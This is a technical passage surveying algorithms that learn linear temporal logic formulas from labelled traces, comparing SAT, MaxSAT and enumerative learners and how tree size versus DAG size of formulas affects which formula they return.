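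A formula that uses the new operator needs one node for it, as it would for any other label. This is already true of F and G, which have their own labels even though they can be written with U. With a longer list of labels, the solver has more possibilities to rule out at each n, but the search may end at a smaller n.

### How far the search gets

To test their program, Neider and Gavran took nine common specification patterns, such as G(p₁ → G ¬p₀), and generated random lassos with ten stored steps each. They labelled each lasso by whether it satisfied the pattern, and added one irrelevant proposition as noise. The resulting 192 samples ranged in size from 50 to 5,000. The SAT-based learner handled large samples, but often timed out once the sample size passed about 2,000.

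Their second algorithm does not guarantee a smallest formula. It runs the SAT-based learner on small subsets of the traces and joins the resulting formulas in a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that classifies a trace. With subsets of size 3, it finished on all 192 samples, in 21 seconds on average. Larger subsets gave smaller decision trees, but some runs timed out again, including 8 at size 10 under the same sampling strategy. The formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as the minimal ones. About 70% were the same size, and a few were four times as large.

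These ratios count distinct subformulas, which favours decision trees. A tree becomes a formula by joining the tests on each accepting path with ∧ and the paths with ∨, so a test near the root occurs in many paths. One example in a talk on Neider and Gavran's work is

(G(q → p) ∧ p) ∨ (G(q → p) ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬F q)

It has 11 distinct subformulas but 18 tree nodes. Counted in tree nodes, the average increase could well be higher than 1.41.

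### An encoding based on automata

Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, derive almost the same encoding from automata theory. They work with finite traces and search for an alternating automaton, which can track several obligations at once as it reads a trace. Each state is a subformula. For p U q to hold at a step before the last, either q must hold there, or p must hold there and p U q must hold at the next step. For p U q to hold at the last step, q must hold there.

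Their variable RUN(e,t,s) is true if the run on trace e must satisfy node s at step t. For a negative trace, they require a run of the dual automaton, which accepts exactly the traces that the original rejects. They build the dual by swapping ∧ with ∨, U with release and X with weak next, and by negating the literals. A literal is a proposition or its negation, and each takes a single node. Neider and Roy compare the two encodings and also find them nearly identical.

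Camacho and McIlraith use two notions of size that differ when a subformula repeats. They define a formula's size as its number of operators, connectives and literals, which gives 4 for p ∧ X p. The automaton's size is its number of states, one for each distinct subformula, which gives 3. They state that the two sizes are equal for formulas in negation normal form (with negation only on propositions), but this holds only if no subformula repeats. They acknowledge that reusing nodes can make the final formula larger than the bound N.

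To prevent this, they offer optional clauses. With A(s,s′) for "s′ is the first child of s" and B(s,s′) for "s′ is the second child of s", the clauses are

¬A(s,s′) ∨ ¬A(s″,s′) and ¬B(s,s′) ∨ ¬B(s″,s′)

As printed, these clauses do not ban all sharing. They stop a node from being the first child of two parents or the second child of two parents, but it can still be the first child of one and the second child of another. In (p U G q) ∨ F(G q), the node for G q is the second child of U and the first and only child of F, so both clauses hold and the formula still fits into six nodes. Banning all sharing also requires the clause ¬A(s,s′) ∨ ¬B(s″,s′).

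Camacho and McIlraith allowed reuse of subformulas in their tests, on the grounds that it produces more compact automata and arguably simpler models. In one test, the program had to tell apart four ways of shipping five orders in a planning problem. Most of the learned formulas had size 3, and learning took around a tenth of a second. At that size, DAG size and tree size hardly differ, since sharing can save only one node. In a separate test, formulas larger than size 8 took much more computing time.

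A solver-based learner can also count every copy of a repeated subformula. *Towards ILP-based LTLf passive learning* (Ielo, Law and colleagues, 2026) uses answer set programming, in which a solver works from logical rules and constraints. It describes a formula's syntax tree with facts that label each node and link it to its children, and it defines size as the total number of symbols. Roy and Huang also enforce a tree, but in SAT. A learner that enforces a tree needs a separate row of truth values for each copy of a subformula.

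### Searching by graph shape

In *Exact Synthesis of LTL Properties from Traces* (2019), Riener divides the search by the shape of the graph. The program lists partial DAGs, which fix how nodes connect but leave out the operators, then gives each shape to a solver as a separate problem. It still finds a formula of minimum size, and in Riener's evaluation it ran 20 times faster than the best earlier method. The problems can also run in parallel, with a speedup that can exceed the number of processors.

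Three-node shapes include a chain, as in X F p, a fork with two leaves, as in p U q, and a chain with an extra arrow from the top node to the bottom one, as in p ∧ X p. Only the last of these has a solution for the small sample above. The shape determines whether a subformula is shared, so a program of this kind could search only trees by leaving out shapes in which a node has two parents.

### ATLAS counts edges

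ATLAS, the learner by Zhang and colleagues, replaces the search through n = 1, 2, 3 with an optimisation problem called MaxSAT. The solver must satisfy every hard clause, and it satisfies as many soft clauses as it can, or those with the greatest total weight. The hard clauses describe a well-formed formula that is consistent with the traces. Each possible edge between a parent and a child has a soft clause that is satisfied when the edge is absent, so the best solution has the fewest edges. The user sets a maximum number of nodes, so ATLAS can miss a consistent formula that needs more.

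The edge count lies between tree size and DAG size. Each use of a subformula costs one edge, and the edges inside the subformula count only once. A proposition has no edges inside it, so repeating one saves nothing:

| Formula | Tree nodes | Distinct subformulas | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| p ∧ X p | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| q ∧ X p | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| (p U G q) ∨ F(G q) | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| (p ∧ X p) ∧ X X(p ∧ X p) | 11 | 6 | 7 |
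| p ∧ X(p ∧ X(p ∧ X p)) | 10 | 7 | 9 |

The last two formulas mean the same thing, but ATLAS prefers the one with the larger tree because sharing p ∧ X p avoids counting its edges again.

For a formula with D distinct subformulas, b of them with a binary operator at the top and a of them propositions, the number of edges is

D + b − a

The one exception is an operator with the same node on both sides, as in F G p ∨ F G p. It contributes one edge instead of two because ATLAS minimises the union of the left-child and right-child relations, and a union contains each pair only once.

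Because of the term b − a, the objective favours formulas with many propositions and few binary operators. Minimising it doesn't guarantee the fewest distinct subformulas, although Zhang and colleagues write that minimising over the DAG does. In the 16-trace sample from the previous section, the objective picks a formula with six distinct subformulas over one with five.

Users can constrain the formula's shape with conditions in first-order logic. To forbid sharing, they require that every node other than a proposition has at most one parent and that no node has the same left and right child. The second condition is necessary because both sides of F G p ∨ F G p could otherwise use the same F G p node, which would have only one parent, the ∨. To impose negation normal form, users require the child of every ¬ to be a proposition. For a pattern such as G(φ → F ψ), they fix the top nodes and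 can forbid temporal operators inside φ and ψ.

Zhang and colleagues show why a user might want this with an algorithm that prevents two processes from being in a critical section at the same time. Every run starts with process 0 at its first instruction, so with only positive traces, a learner that minimises size can return the proposition for "process 0 is at its first instruction". Adding more runs doesn't help, because they all start that way. With ATLAS, the user can ask for a formula of the form G φ, where φ has no temporal operators and mentions the critical sections as much as possible. The result is G(¬(cs₀ ∧ cs₁)), which means that the processes are never both in the critical section.

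ATLAS was at least as fast as Neider and Gavran's program, Flie, on 417 of 485 problems without extra constraints from their benchmark, including problems on which both ran out of time. ATLAS averaged 66.76 seconds and Flie 96.83, with each timeout counted as the full 180 seconds. Zhang and colleagues credit MaxSAT solving, which can reuse intermediate results where Flie starts a new search for each n. But the programs also differ in their solver, size objective and treatment of "until", so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

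ATLAS unfolds "until" one step at a time. The formula q U p is true if p is true now, or if q is true now and q U p is true at the next step. On a loop where q is always true and p never is, this rule alone would let the solver mark q U p as true everywhere, since its truth at each step would follow from its truth at the next. ATLAS therefore also requires p to be true at some step that the trace can still reach.

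The other benchmark consists of 138 problems with constraints. Here Zhang and colleagues also ran LTLSketcher, the program by Lutz and colleagues that fills gaps in a partly written formula. The table gives the number of problems solved within 180 seconds:

| Task | Problems | ATLAS | Flie | LTLSketcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical-section algorithm | 30 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Voting machine | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
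| Repairing a specification | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Weakening an invariant | 78 | 53 | 30 | 11 |

The setting favored ATLAS because Flie could only list consistent formulas until one was on a list of expected answers, and LTLSketcher had a single attempt with the closest template it could express. The results still show that listing formulas by size is a slow way to find one of a particular form. Zhang and colleagues did not run either benchmark with sharing forbidden, so they give no evidence on how much time the ban adds or how often it changes the learned formula.

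### Noisy traces and positive traces only

Other learners reuse the node-and-label part of the encoding and so also use DAG size. Neider and Roy describe a version by Gaglione and colleagues for samples with wrong labels. It also uses MaxSAT, but here the clauses that describe the graph are hard, and some of those that tie the formula to the traces' labels are soft. The solver looks for a formula with n nodes that misclassifies as few traces as possible. In the small sample above, the formula p is wrong only on {p}{}{}, one trace in three. A user who tolerates that error rate gets p at n = 1 instead of p ∧ X p at n = 3.

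The learner for positive traces from the previous section works within a size limit, so the size measure determines which formulas it can return. With a limit of six, it can return (p ∧ X p) ∧ X X(p ∧ X p) under DAG size but not under tree size.

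## Why do search-based learners count every node of the tree?

Search-based learners discard most of the formulas they build. If two formulas have the same truth values throughout the sample, either can serve as part of a larger formula, so the learner keeps only the smaller one. Under tree size, this never loses the smallest consistent formula, because the sizes of the parts add up. Under DAG size, it can lose that formula, because the discarded part may have shared a subformula with the rest of the answer.

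### Building formulas by size

*LTL learning on GPUs* (Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger, 2024) presents the first learner for temporal formulas that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that applies the same instructions to many pieces of data at once. The learner builds formulas from small to large, using the procedure from the introduction. To build formulas of size 4, it applies a unary operator to each formula of size 3, and uses a binary operator to join each proposition with each formula of size 2, in either order. Bolt, the tool by Bathie and colleagues, uses the same algorithm on an ordinary processor. The method comes from program synthesis, where programs write other programs from examples. *Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (2020) traces it to two program synthesis tools, Transit and Escher.

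The GPU learner has seven operators: ¬, ∧, ∨, X, F, G and U. With two propositions, they give the following numbers of formulas:

| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 2 | 8 | 44 | 272 | 1,808 | 12,608 | 90,992 | 673,856 |

Towards the end of the table, each extra node multiplies the number of formulas by about seven. The program finishes each size before starting the next, so the first consistent formula it finds has the smallest possible tree. To reach larger sizes, it has to avoid building most formulas and test the rest quickly.

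### Truth values as rows of bits

For each formula and each trace, the program stores a row of bits, one per step. A bit is 1 if the formula is true at that step and 0 if it is false. On the trace {p}{p}{q}{}{q}, the row for p is 11000 and the row for q is 00101. The program computes the row of a larger formula using only the rows of its parts.

The Boolean operators work bit by bit. For X, the program shifts the row one place to the left and fills the last place with 0, so X q has the row 01010.

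For F, the program could shift the row by one place again and again and join all the results with "or". It's much faster to double the distance each time. Starting from the row for q:

| Shift | Shifted row | Result after "or" |
|---|---|---|
| start | | 00101 |
| 1 | 01010 | 01111 |
| 2 | 11100 | 11111 |
| 4 | 10000 | 11111 |

After the shift by 1, a bit is 1 if q is true at that step or the next one. The bit covers four steps after the shift by 2 and eight after the shift by 4. A trace of 64 steps takes six shifts instead of 63.

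"Until" needs two rows that change together. Let a start as the row for p and b as the row for q. For each distance d = 1, 2, 4 and so on, the program computes

b ← b ∨ (a ∧ (b shifted by d))

a ← a ∧ (a shifted by d)

On the same trace, this gives:

| Shift | b | a |
|---|---|---|
| start | 00101 | 11000 |
| 1 | 01101 | 10000 |
| 2 | 11101 | 00000 |
| 4 | 11101 | 00000 |

After the shift by 2, for example, a is 1 where p holds for four steps in a row, and b is 1 where q arrives within four steps and p holds until then. The final row, 11101, is the row for p U q in the table of truth values in the introduction. (The Python code that Bathie and colleagues print for "until" leaves out the "and" in the update of a. On the trace {}{p}{q}, it would make p U q true at step 0, where neither p nor q holds.)

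Valizadeh and colleagues prove that the number of such operations grows with the logarithm of the trace length, while the work in earlier learners grew at least as fast as the square of the length. The code also contains no if-then branches, which suits a GPU. In their benchmarks, the learner handled at least 2,048 times as many traces as existing learners and was at least 46 times faster on average. The existing learners were written for ordinary processors, so the GPU hardware accounts for part of the gain.

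The program checks only the first bit of each row to decide whether a formula is consistent. It has to store the other bits because temporal operators use them to compute the values of larger formulas. On the trace above, p and p U q are both true at step 0, but X X p is false there and X X(p U q) is true.

### Keeping one formula for each set of rows

Two formulas are observationally equivalent on a sample if they have the same row on every trace in it, though they may differ on other traces. According to *Efficient Bottom-Up Synthesis for Programs with Local Variables* (2023), Hennessy and Milner introduced the idea in 1980 to define the meaning of concurrent programs, and researchers later used it to shrink searches. When a new formula has the same rows as one already stored, the learner discards it and never uses it to build larger formulas.

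The sample from the previous section shows how much this saves. The formulas of size 1 and 2 have these rows:

| Formula | {p}{p}{} (positive) | {p}{}{} (negative) | {}{p}{} (negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 110 | 100 | 010 |
| ¬p | 001 | 011 | 101 |
| X p | 100 | 000 | 100 |
| F p | 110 | 100 | 110 |
| G p | 000 | 000 | 000 |

With implication as an eighth operator, there are 20 formulas of size 3. Sixteen repeat rows the program has already computed. For example, X X p is false everywhere, like G p, and both F X p and X F p match X p. The program keeps one formula for each of the four new rows, such as X ¬p, F ¬p, G ¬p and ¬X p. At size 4 it then builds at most 48 formulas instead of 112. One of them is p ∧ X p, which separates the traces.

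Combining formulas that have new rows can produce a formula whose rows have already appeared, so the program has to check every formula it builds. Valizadeh and colleagues call this check the most demanding part of the search. They also conjecture that the share of formulas with a new meaning tends to zero as formulas grow.

Roy and Huang also build formulas from small to large, but they can't discard formulas this way. Their learner looks for traces that distinguish candidate formulas, so it must keep those that agree on the sample so far. It drops only forms that it can always replace with a smaller formula, such as F F φ or X φ ∧ X ψ, and its collection can reach 5.1 million candidates. It still took 8.8 seconds on targets of size 7, compared with 22.4 for a SAT-based version. Both versions count tree nodes, so the size measure doesn't explain the difference. The rule for X φ ∧ X ψ does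 depend on counting tree nodes, because X(φ ∧ ψ) always has one fewer. The replacement isn't always smaller when distinct subformulas are counted, since X p ∧ X X p and X(p ∧ X p) both have four.

### Why the smallest tree survives

The program can safely discard formulas, even ones that the smallest consistent formula may contain, because for every formula φ it builds one with the same rows and at most the same tree size. The following argument shows this.

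The proof goes by induction on the size of φ. If φ is a proposition, the program either keeps it or has already kept another proposition with the same rows. Now suppose that φ is ψ ∘ χ for some binary operator ∘. Both parts are smaller than φ, so the store contains a formula ψ′ with the rows of ψ and a formula χ′ with the rows of χ, neither larger than the original. The program combines them into ψ′ ∘ χ′. This formula has the same rows as φ, because an operator's result depends only on the rows of its parts. For its size we get

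tree(ψ′ ∘ χ′) = 1 + tree(ψ′) + tree(χ′) ≤ 1 + tree(ψ) + tree(χ) = tree(φ)

If the program also discards ψ′ ∘ χ′, the store already holds a formula with the same rows. That formula came earlier, so it is no larger. The argument for unary operators is the same with one part instead of two.

If φ is a smallest consistent formula, the program therefore builds a formula with the same tree size and the same rows, which makes it consistent too. This formula may differ from φ and disagree with it on unseen traces, so discarding sometimes also determines which smallest formula the program returns.

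*Eco Search* (Matricon, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2024) gives this argument for programs in general. *Checking Equality-Saturation Merge and Extraction Certificates* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) formally proves the related result that a bottom-up procedure for picking one expression from each class of equal expressions reaches the minimum cost when costs are additive.

Matricon and colleagues add that when a user restricts the shape of the formula, the program must compare only formulas that can stand in the same place. Suppose the user allows only G φ, where φ has no temporal operators. If F r and p ∧ q have the same rows, the program would normally keep F r, which is smaller, and discard p ∧ q. But F r can't go under the G, so the program would have discarded the formula it could use.

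### Why the smallest DAG can get lost

The inequality above relies on one fact: if the parts get no larger, neither does the whole. DAG size lacks this property, because the parts may share subformulas. The following small example is a derivation, not a published result. Add a second proposition q to the three traces:

| Trace | Label | Row for p | Row for q | Row for X p | Row for X q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
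| {p,q}{p,q}{} | positive | 110 | 110 | 100 | 100 |
| {p,q}{}{} | negative | 100 | 100 | 000 | 000 |
| {q}{p,q}{} | negative | 010 | 110 | 100 | 100 |

After step 0, p and q are true at the same steps, so X p and X q have the same rows. Both have DAG size 2, so neither is smaller. Suppose the program keeps X q and discards X p.

The smallest consistent formula under DAG size is p ∧ X p, with three distinct subformulas. To see that it has no rival apart from X p ∧ p, consider which propositions a formula with at most three distinct subformulas can contain:

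- **Only q:** The positive trace and the second negative trace have q at the same steps, so no such formula can separate them.
- **Only p:** As far as p is concerned, these are the traces of the previous section, where p ∧ X p and X p ∧ p were the only solutions of this size.
- **Both p and q:** The formula must join them directly with one binary operator. On the positive trace and the first negative trace, p and q are both true at step 0. A Boolean operator gives the same result on both, and p U q and q U p are true on both.

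Both solutions contain X p, which the program has discarded. The smallest formulas it can still find, such as p ∧ X q, have four distinct subformulas, so it misses the minimum. Discarding X p does no harm under tree size, because p ∧ X p and p ∧ X q both have four nodes.

A different rule for ties doesn't help. If the program keeps X p and discards X q, we can swap the names p and q in all three traces. The smallest formula is then q ∧ X q, which contains the discarded X q.

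Keeping all the tied formulas would fix this example, but sometimes the best choice is a part that costs more on its own. The same problem arises when compilers choose among equal expressions. They can store these in an e-graph, a data structure that groups equal expressions into classes, and must then pick one expression from each class they need. *SPORES* (2020), a paper on optimising linear algebra, gives an example in which one part of an expression can use an operator of cost 1 or one of cost 2. Each operator needs an input of cost 4, and so does the other part of the expression. With the operator of cost 1, the two parts need different inputs, so the total is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. With the operator of cost 2, they can share an input, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6.

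Picking the best expression from an e-graph under DAG cost is NP-hard in general, as *e-boost* (2025) notes. *Fast and Optimal Extraction for Sparse Equality Graphs* proves that even getting within a constant factor of the optimum is hard, although an exact algorithm works well when the graph is sparse. These results don't carry over directly to learning from traces, which is NP-complete anyway, but they make it unlikely that a learner could use a simple rule to decide which formula to keep under DAG size.

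Tree size isn't the natural measure for every purpose. According to *e-boost*, it greatly overestimates the cost of a circuit, where several parts can use the same logic gate. A search by tree size can still share parts in memory. Matricon and colleagues store each program as an operator with pointers to its parts, so a part that occurs twice is stored only once, though they still add its cost twice.

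A search can also count distinct subformulas if it fixes the shape of the formula's graph in advance. Neider and Roy describe an enumerative learner that, like Riener's, searches through partial DAGs.

### Replacement inside one formula

The earlier argument by Bordais and Neider, in which one subformula replaces another with the same rows, does work for DAG size, because the replacement is already part of the formula and adds no new subformulas. A search program takes its replacement from a store of formulas built before it chose what to combine them with. In the example above, X q adds q, which p ∧ X p does not contain. Bordais and Neider's argument allows no replacement within p ∧ X p, because its three subformulas all have different rows.

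Bordais and Neider also describe an algorithm that works with rows instead of listing formulas. It starts with the rows of the propositions and repeatedly applies every operator to the rows it has until nothing new appears. A consistent formula exists exactly when one of these sets of rows has the right first bits. There are finitely many possible sets of rows, so the algorithm always stops, even if the operators can't separate the sample.

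The algorithm decides whether a consistent formula exists but doesn't look for the smallest one. Bordais and Neider point out that the GPU learner implicitly uses the same approach. The learner also goes through the rows in order of cost, so the first solution it finds has the lowest cost, as long as costs are additive.

### Setting a price for each operator

The proof for tree size never uses the fact that every operator counts as one node. It therefore also covers the weighted operators from an earlier section. Valizadeh and colleagues call such a measure a cost-homomorphism, and require the weight, or price, of each operator and proposition to be a positive whole number:

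cost(φ ∘ ψ) = cost(∘) + cost(φ) + cost(ψ)

The program now builds formulas in order of cost, and keeping one cheapest formula for each set of rows is still safe.

A high enough weight keeps an operator out of the result. Suppose a consistent formula without the operator has total weight c. Any formula that contains the operator has a total weight greater than the operator's, because it also has at least one proposition. Once the operator's weight reaches c, the learner can't return a formula that contains it.

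In the introduction, p U q was the smallest formula that accepts {p}{p}{q} and {q}{}{} and rejects {p}{}{q} and {p}{p}{}. Its size is 3 when every node has weight 1. The formula q ∨ G(p ∨ q), which doesn't contain U, also separates these traces and has size 6. If the weight of U rises to 5, every formula with U has size at least 7, because U takes two arguments. The learner then returns a formula without U, which may have a different meaning. For example, on {p}{p}{p}, which is not in the sample, q ∨ G(p ∨ q) is true and p U q is false.

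Giving U ("until") a high weight differs from removing it when the remaining operators can't separate the sample. A learner with the high weight still returns a formula containing U, while a learner without U returns nothing.

Operator weights can also come from data. Matricon and colleagues have a neural network predict how likely each operator is, and they use the negative logarithm of this probability as the operator's weight. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, searching programs in order of increasing total weight tries the most likely ones first. Their search algorithm handles such weights without slowing down as the search proceeds. It solved 12% to 70% more tasks than earlier algorithms of its kind on two benchmarks for writing programs from examples. They did not test it on temporal formulas.

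### Where the GPU learner gives up minimality

Even with only one formula for each set of rows, the store soon becomes too large for memory. The GPU learner saves space in two ways, and either can make it miss the smallest formula.

To check whether rows are new, the program compresses them to 126 bits with a hash function, which maps long strings of bits to short ones. If two different sets of rows get the same short string, the program treats the later formula as a repeat and discards it. This random rejection doesn't affect consistency, which the program checks on the full rows, but the program can no longer build formulas that need the discarded part, so it may miss the smallest one. Samples with at most 126 steps in total need no compression, so the result is minimal, but even four traces of 32 steps exceed that limit.

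In the developers' own tests, the learned formulas were only about 0.2% larger with a good hash function, and a little over 2.5% larger with a crude one that keeps just the first few bits of each row. The developers expected formulas to grow gradually as they blanked out more of the 126 bits. They cannot explain why the learner instead kept finding minimal formulas until roughly 60 to 75 bits were left, and below that mostly ran out of memory or time.

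**Divide and conquer.** If the sample is too large, the program splits the positive traces into P₁ and P₂ and the negative traces into N₁ and N₂. It learns a formula φ<sub>ij</sub> that separates P<sub>i</sub> from N<sub>j</sub> for each of the four pairs, then combines them:

(φ₁₁ ∧ φ₁₂) ∨ (φ₂₁ ∧ φ₂₂)

A trace in P₁ satisfies the left half, a trace in P₂ satisfies the right half, and a trace in N₁ or N₂ fails one formula in each half. The result is consistent but can be far from minimal. Even if a single formula separates the whole sample, each quarter may have a different smallest formula. Four formulas of size 5, joined by three connectives, give a result of size 23.

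A variant learns a formula from a random selection of traces and then fixes the formula's errors on the rest. This often gives smaller formulas, because a few traces can be enough to find a formula that works for nearly all the traces.

### Bolt's switch to "and" and "or"

If Bolt has found no solution by size 8, it stops guaranteeing a minimal formula and switches to joining the stored formulas with only ∧ and ∨.

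From then on, Bolt needs only the first bit of each row, because the results of "and" and "or" don't depend on later steps. This saves memory and makes more formulas equivalent. Over 780 tasks, the number of stored formulas fell by a factor of 3.54 on average and 48 at most.

Bolt can also discard a formula if another one dominates it, meaning that the other weighs no more and correctly classifies every trace that the first does, even if the two differ on other traces. Replacing the dominated formula inside a combination of "and" and "or" never adds weight or causes a new mistake. This would fail with negation, because negating a formula that is wrong on every trace produces a solution. The argument also depends on weights adding up, so it has the same weakness under DAG size as observational equivalence. Bolt compares each formula only with a few of the most accurate ones, since a full check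 would compare every pair.

Bolt then joins formulas in order of weight, but keeps only the 100 most accurate at each weight. If it reaches weight 70 without a solution, it splits the sample in two and solves the halves separately. This finds a solution whenever one exists. A solution exists exactly when, for each pair of a positive and a negative trace, some stored formula accepts the positive trace and rejects the negative one.

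This search can miss the smallest formula for two reasons. First, the 100 formulas kept at some weight may not include one of its parts. Second, the formula may apply a temporal operator to a large part, as in G(p → X(q U (r ∧ F s))), which has ten nodes. Bolt can't build this formula after the switch, although a combination of smaller formulas may separate the same traces.

### How much the switch costs

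Bathie and colleagues compared Bolt with Scarlet, a learner for a fragment of the logic without "until", on 15,595 tasks with a 60-second limit per task. A tool's size ratio is the size of its learned formula relative to the smallest that any of their runs found for the same task, averaged over the tasks the tool solved. A ratio of 1.00 therefore doesn't prove that its formulas are minimal.

| Tasks | Number | Solved by Scarlet | Solved by Bolt | Scarlet's size ratio | Bolt's size ratio |
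|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15,595 | 11,468 | 14,374 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| Random conjunctions | 8,172 | 7,549 | 8,074 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Subset | 1,800 | 1,304 | 1,082 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Random Boolean combinations | 1,499 | 771 | 1,440 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| Subword | 1,256 | 532 | 1,182 | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| Hamming | 500 | 3 | 304 | 1.65 | 1.16 |

Bolt solved 92% of the tasks and Scarlet 74%. Bolt was more than 100 times faster on over 70% of them, and its formulas were no larger than Scarlet's in 98% of cases. More than half of the tasks are random conjunctions, which both tools mostly solve, so the overall averages don't show the large differences on other tasks. In the Hamming tasks, the negative traces differ from a single positive trace in only a few bits. Bolt solved 304 of these and Scarlet 3, but Bolt's formulas were on average at least 16% larger than necessary. Scarlet did better on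 the Subset tasks, whose formulas fit its fragment well because they have the form F a ∧ F b ∧ F c.

The GPU learner can't handle traces of 64 steps or more, which leaves 11,038 tasks for comparing it with Bolt. It solved 10,948 of them, and Bolt solved 10,259. The two learners use different operators, so their formula sizes are hard to compare.

Bathie and colleagues also ran Bolt without the switch, as a plain enumeration. On every task it either found a minimal formula or ran out of time, and it solved fewer tasks overall. The switch therefore lets Bolt solve more tasks, but with slightly larger formulas, and the size at which it switches affects both results. If Bolt switches later, it spends more time on the exhaustive search and times out more often. Switching earlier leaves it with fewer formulas to combine, and it solves about as many tasks but returns much larger formulas.

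## What does it cost to leave out release, implication or constants?

"Next", "until", ¬ and ∧ are enough to define every other operator discussed so far. If ¬ can appear anywhere in a formula, a learner without "always" or "release" can express the same properties as a learner that has them. Some properties need longer formulas without those operators, though, so the learner may return a shorter formula with a different meaning instead.

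Release, p R q, is true if q holds up to and including the first step at which p holds, or forever if p never does. If q means that an alarm is sounding and p means that someone acknowledges it, then p R q means that the alarm does not stop before it is acknowledged. Release is defined as ¬(¬p U ¬q), where U is "until".

The table shows how replacing an operator with an equivalent formula affects size, counting ¬ as a separate node. N is weak next, which is true at the last step of a finite trace. Weak until, p W q, is true if p U q is true or p holds forever.

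| Formula | Size with its own operator | Written without it | Tree size | DAG size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 1 | p ∨ ¬p | 4 | 3 |
| true | 1 | p → p | 3 | 2 |
| F p | 2 | true U p | 3 | 3 |
| G p | 2 | ¬F¬p | 4 | 4 |
| G p | 2 | ¬((p ∨ ¬p) U ¬p) | 8 | 5 |
| G p | 2 | ¬(p U ¬p) | 5 | 4 |
| N p | 2 | ¬X¬p | 4 | 4 |
| p → q | 3 | ¬p ∨ q | 4 | 4 |
| p R q | 3 | ¬(¬p U ¬q) | 6 | 6 |
| p W q | 3 | (p U q) ∨ G p | 6 | 5 |
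| p ↔ q | 3 | (p → q) ∧ (q → p) | 7 | 5 |

The eight-node version of G p comes from applying the textbook definitions when the learner has U but no F, G or constant "true". A learner that minimises size would not return it, because ¬(p U ¬p) is equivalent and has five nodes. If p ever fails, it holds at every step before its first failure, so p U ¬p is true exactly when p fails at some point.

This shorter form contains its argument twice. For a formula φ with |φ| tree nodes, ¬(φ U ¬φ) has 2|φ| + 3 nodes, while the textbook version has |φ| + 7. The two trees are the same size when φ has four nodes, and the textbook version is smaller when φ has more. Under DAG size, the short form is never larger, because the repeated φ is counted only once.

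### Definitions that repeat an argument

Suppose an operator's definition uses its first argument φ i times and its second argument ψ j times, and adds c other nodes. The written-out formula has c + i|φ| + j|ψ| tree nodes. If i and j are both 1, as for release, replacing each use of the operator adds a fixed number of nodes. If either is 2, the replacement duplicates that whole argument, including any copies made by earlier replacements inside it. Under DAG size, each replacement substitutes at most c nodes for one, whatever i and j are.

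Four formulas with three operators each show the difference. With its own operator available, each has seven nodes.

| Formula | Tree size when written out | DAG size when written out |
|---|---|---|
| ((a R b) R c) R d | 12 | 12 |
| a W (b W (c W d)) | 16 | 13 |
| ((a W b) W c) W d | 36 | 13 |
| a ↔ (b ↔ (c ↔ d)) | 43 | 13 |

The first row would have 16 nodes, but two pairs of negations cancel. The definition of weak until repeats only its left argument, so each level of nesting adds five nodes on the right, but doubles the tree and adds four nodes on the left. "If and only if" repeats both arguments, so nesting on either side makes the tree grow exponentially. With n propositions, the chain in the last row has 6·2<sup>n−1</sup> − 5 tree nodes but only 4n − 3 distinct subformulas.

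Because ↔ is associative, the last row can be regrouped as (a ↔ b) ↔ (c ↔ d), which has 31 tree nodes instead of 43. With equal halves at every level, the tree has 2n² − 1 nodes when n is a power of two. The formula can't be regrouped this way if a temporal operator such as G stands between the levels.

Leaving out "if and only if" can therefore prevent a learner that counts tree nodes from finding a property, while a learner that counts distinct subformulas needs two extra nodes per use. Leaving out implication adds at most one node per use for both kinds of learner. In the 16-trace sample, this was still enough to change "p equals q" from the smallest formula under DAG size to one tied for smallest.

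### When constants matter

If a learner has F and G, it rarely needs "true" or "false" inside a formula. The formula true ∧ φ is equivalent to φ, true U φ to F φ, and φ U true to true. X true is also equivalent to true on a lasso, but on a finite trace it means that there is a next step, so a constant can be useful there.

The GPU learner has no constants and counts "true" as p ∨ ¬p, which has four nodes, so X true has five nodes instead of two. Roy and Huang count ¬p as one node, so X(p ∨ ¬p) would have size 4 in their learner. But their program discards every binary formula that joins a literal to itself or to its opposite, a rule meant to remove only redundant formulas. This removes both p ∨ ¬p and p → p, so the property has to be written as a larger formula, such as X(p → F p), which has five nodes.

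Constants matter more when a sample has only positive traces, because a learner that has "true" as a one-node formula can then return it at once. Without the constant, the learner tries the propositions and a few other short formulas before it reaches a tautology such as p → p. This tautology is especially small under the edge count of ATLAS, with one edge, the same as F p. Zhang and colleagues suggest ruling it out by requiring the two sides of every implication to be different nodes, but this still allows p ∨ ¬p, which has three edges.

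### Samples where the missing operator decides

Adding an operator never makes the smallest consistent formula larger. It can make it smaller, create a tie or have no effect. A two-trace sample shows the first case for G:

- positive: {p}{p}{p}
- negative: {p}{p}{}

With the operators ¬, ∧, ∨, →, X, F, G and U, the smallest consistent formula is G p, with two nodes. The formulas p, X p and F p accept the negative trace, and ¬p rejects the positive one. Without G, the smallest consistent formula is X X p, with three nodes. The learner could still express G p as ¬F¬p, but that has four nodes. No other three-node formula without G is consistent. F X p, X F p, F F p and any formula that joins p to itself accept the negative trace, and formulas that combine one ¬ with one X or F reject the positive trace.

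The learner returns "p at step 2" instead of "always p" under both tree size and DAG size. The trace {p}{}{p} satisfies only "p at step 2", and {p}{p} satisfies only "always p".

The alarm gives an example for release. Again q means that the alarm is sounding and p that someone acknowledges it:

| Trace | Label | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| {p,q}{}{} | positive | acknowledged at once, then silent |
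| {q}{q}{q} | positive | never acknowledged, keeps sounding |
| {q}{}{} | negative | stops without an acknowledgement |

The proposition q holds at the same steps in the first and third traces, and p never holds in the second or third. A consistent formula must therefore mention both propositions, which takes at least three nodes. With release in the operator set, p R q is the only consistent formula of that size. Alternatives such as p ∨ q and p U q accept the negative trace, while others such as p ∧ q and q U p reject the second positive one.

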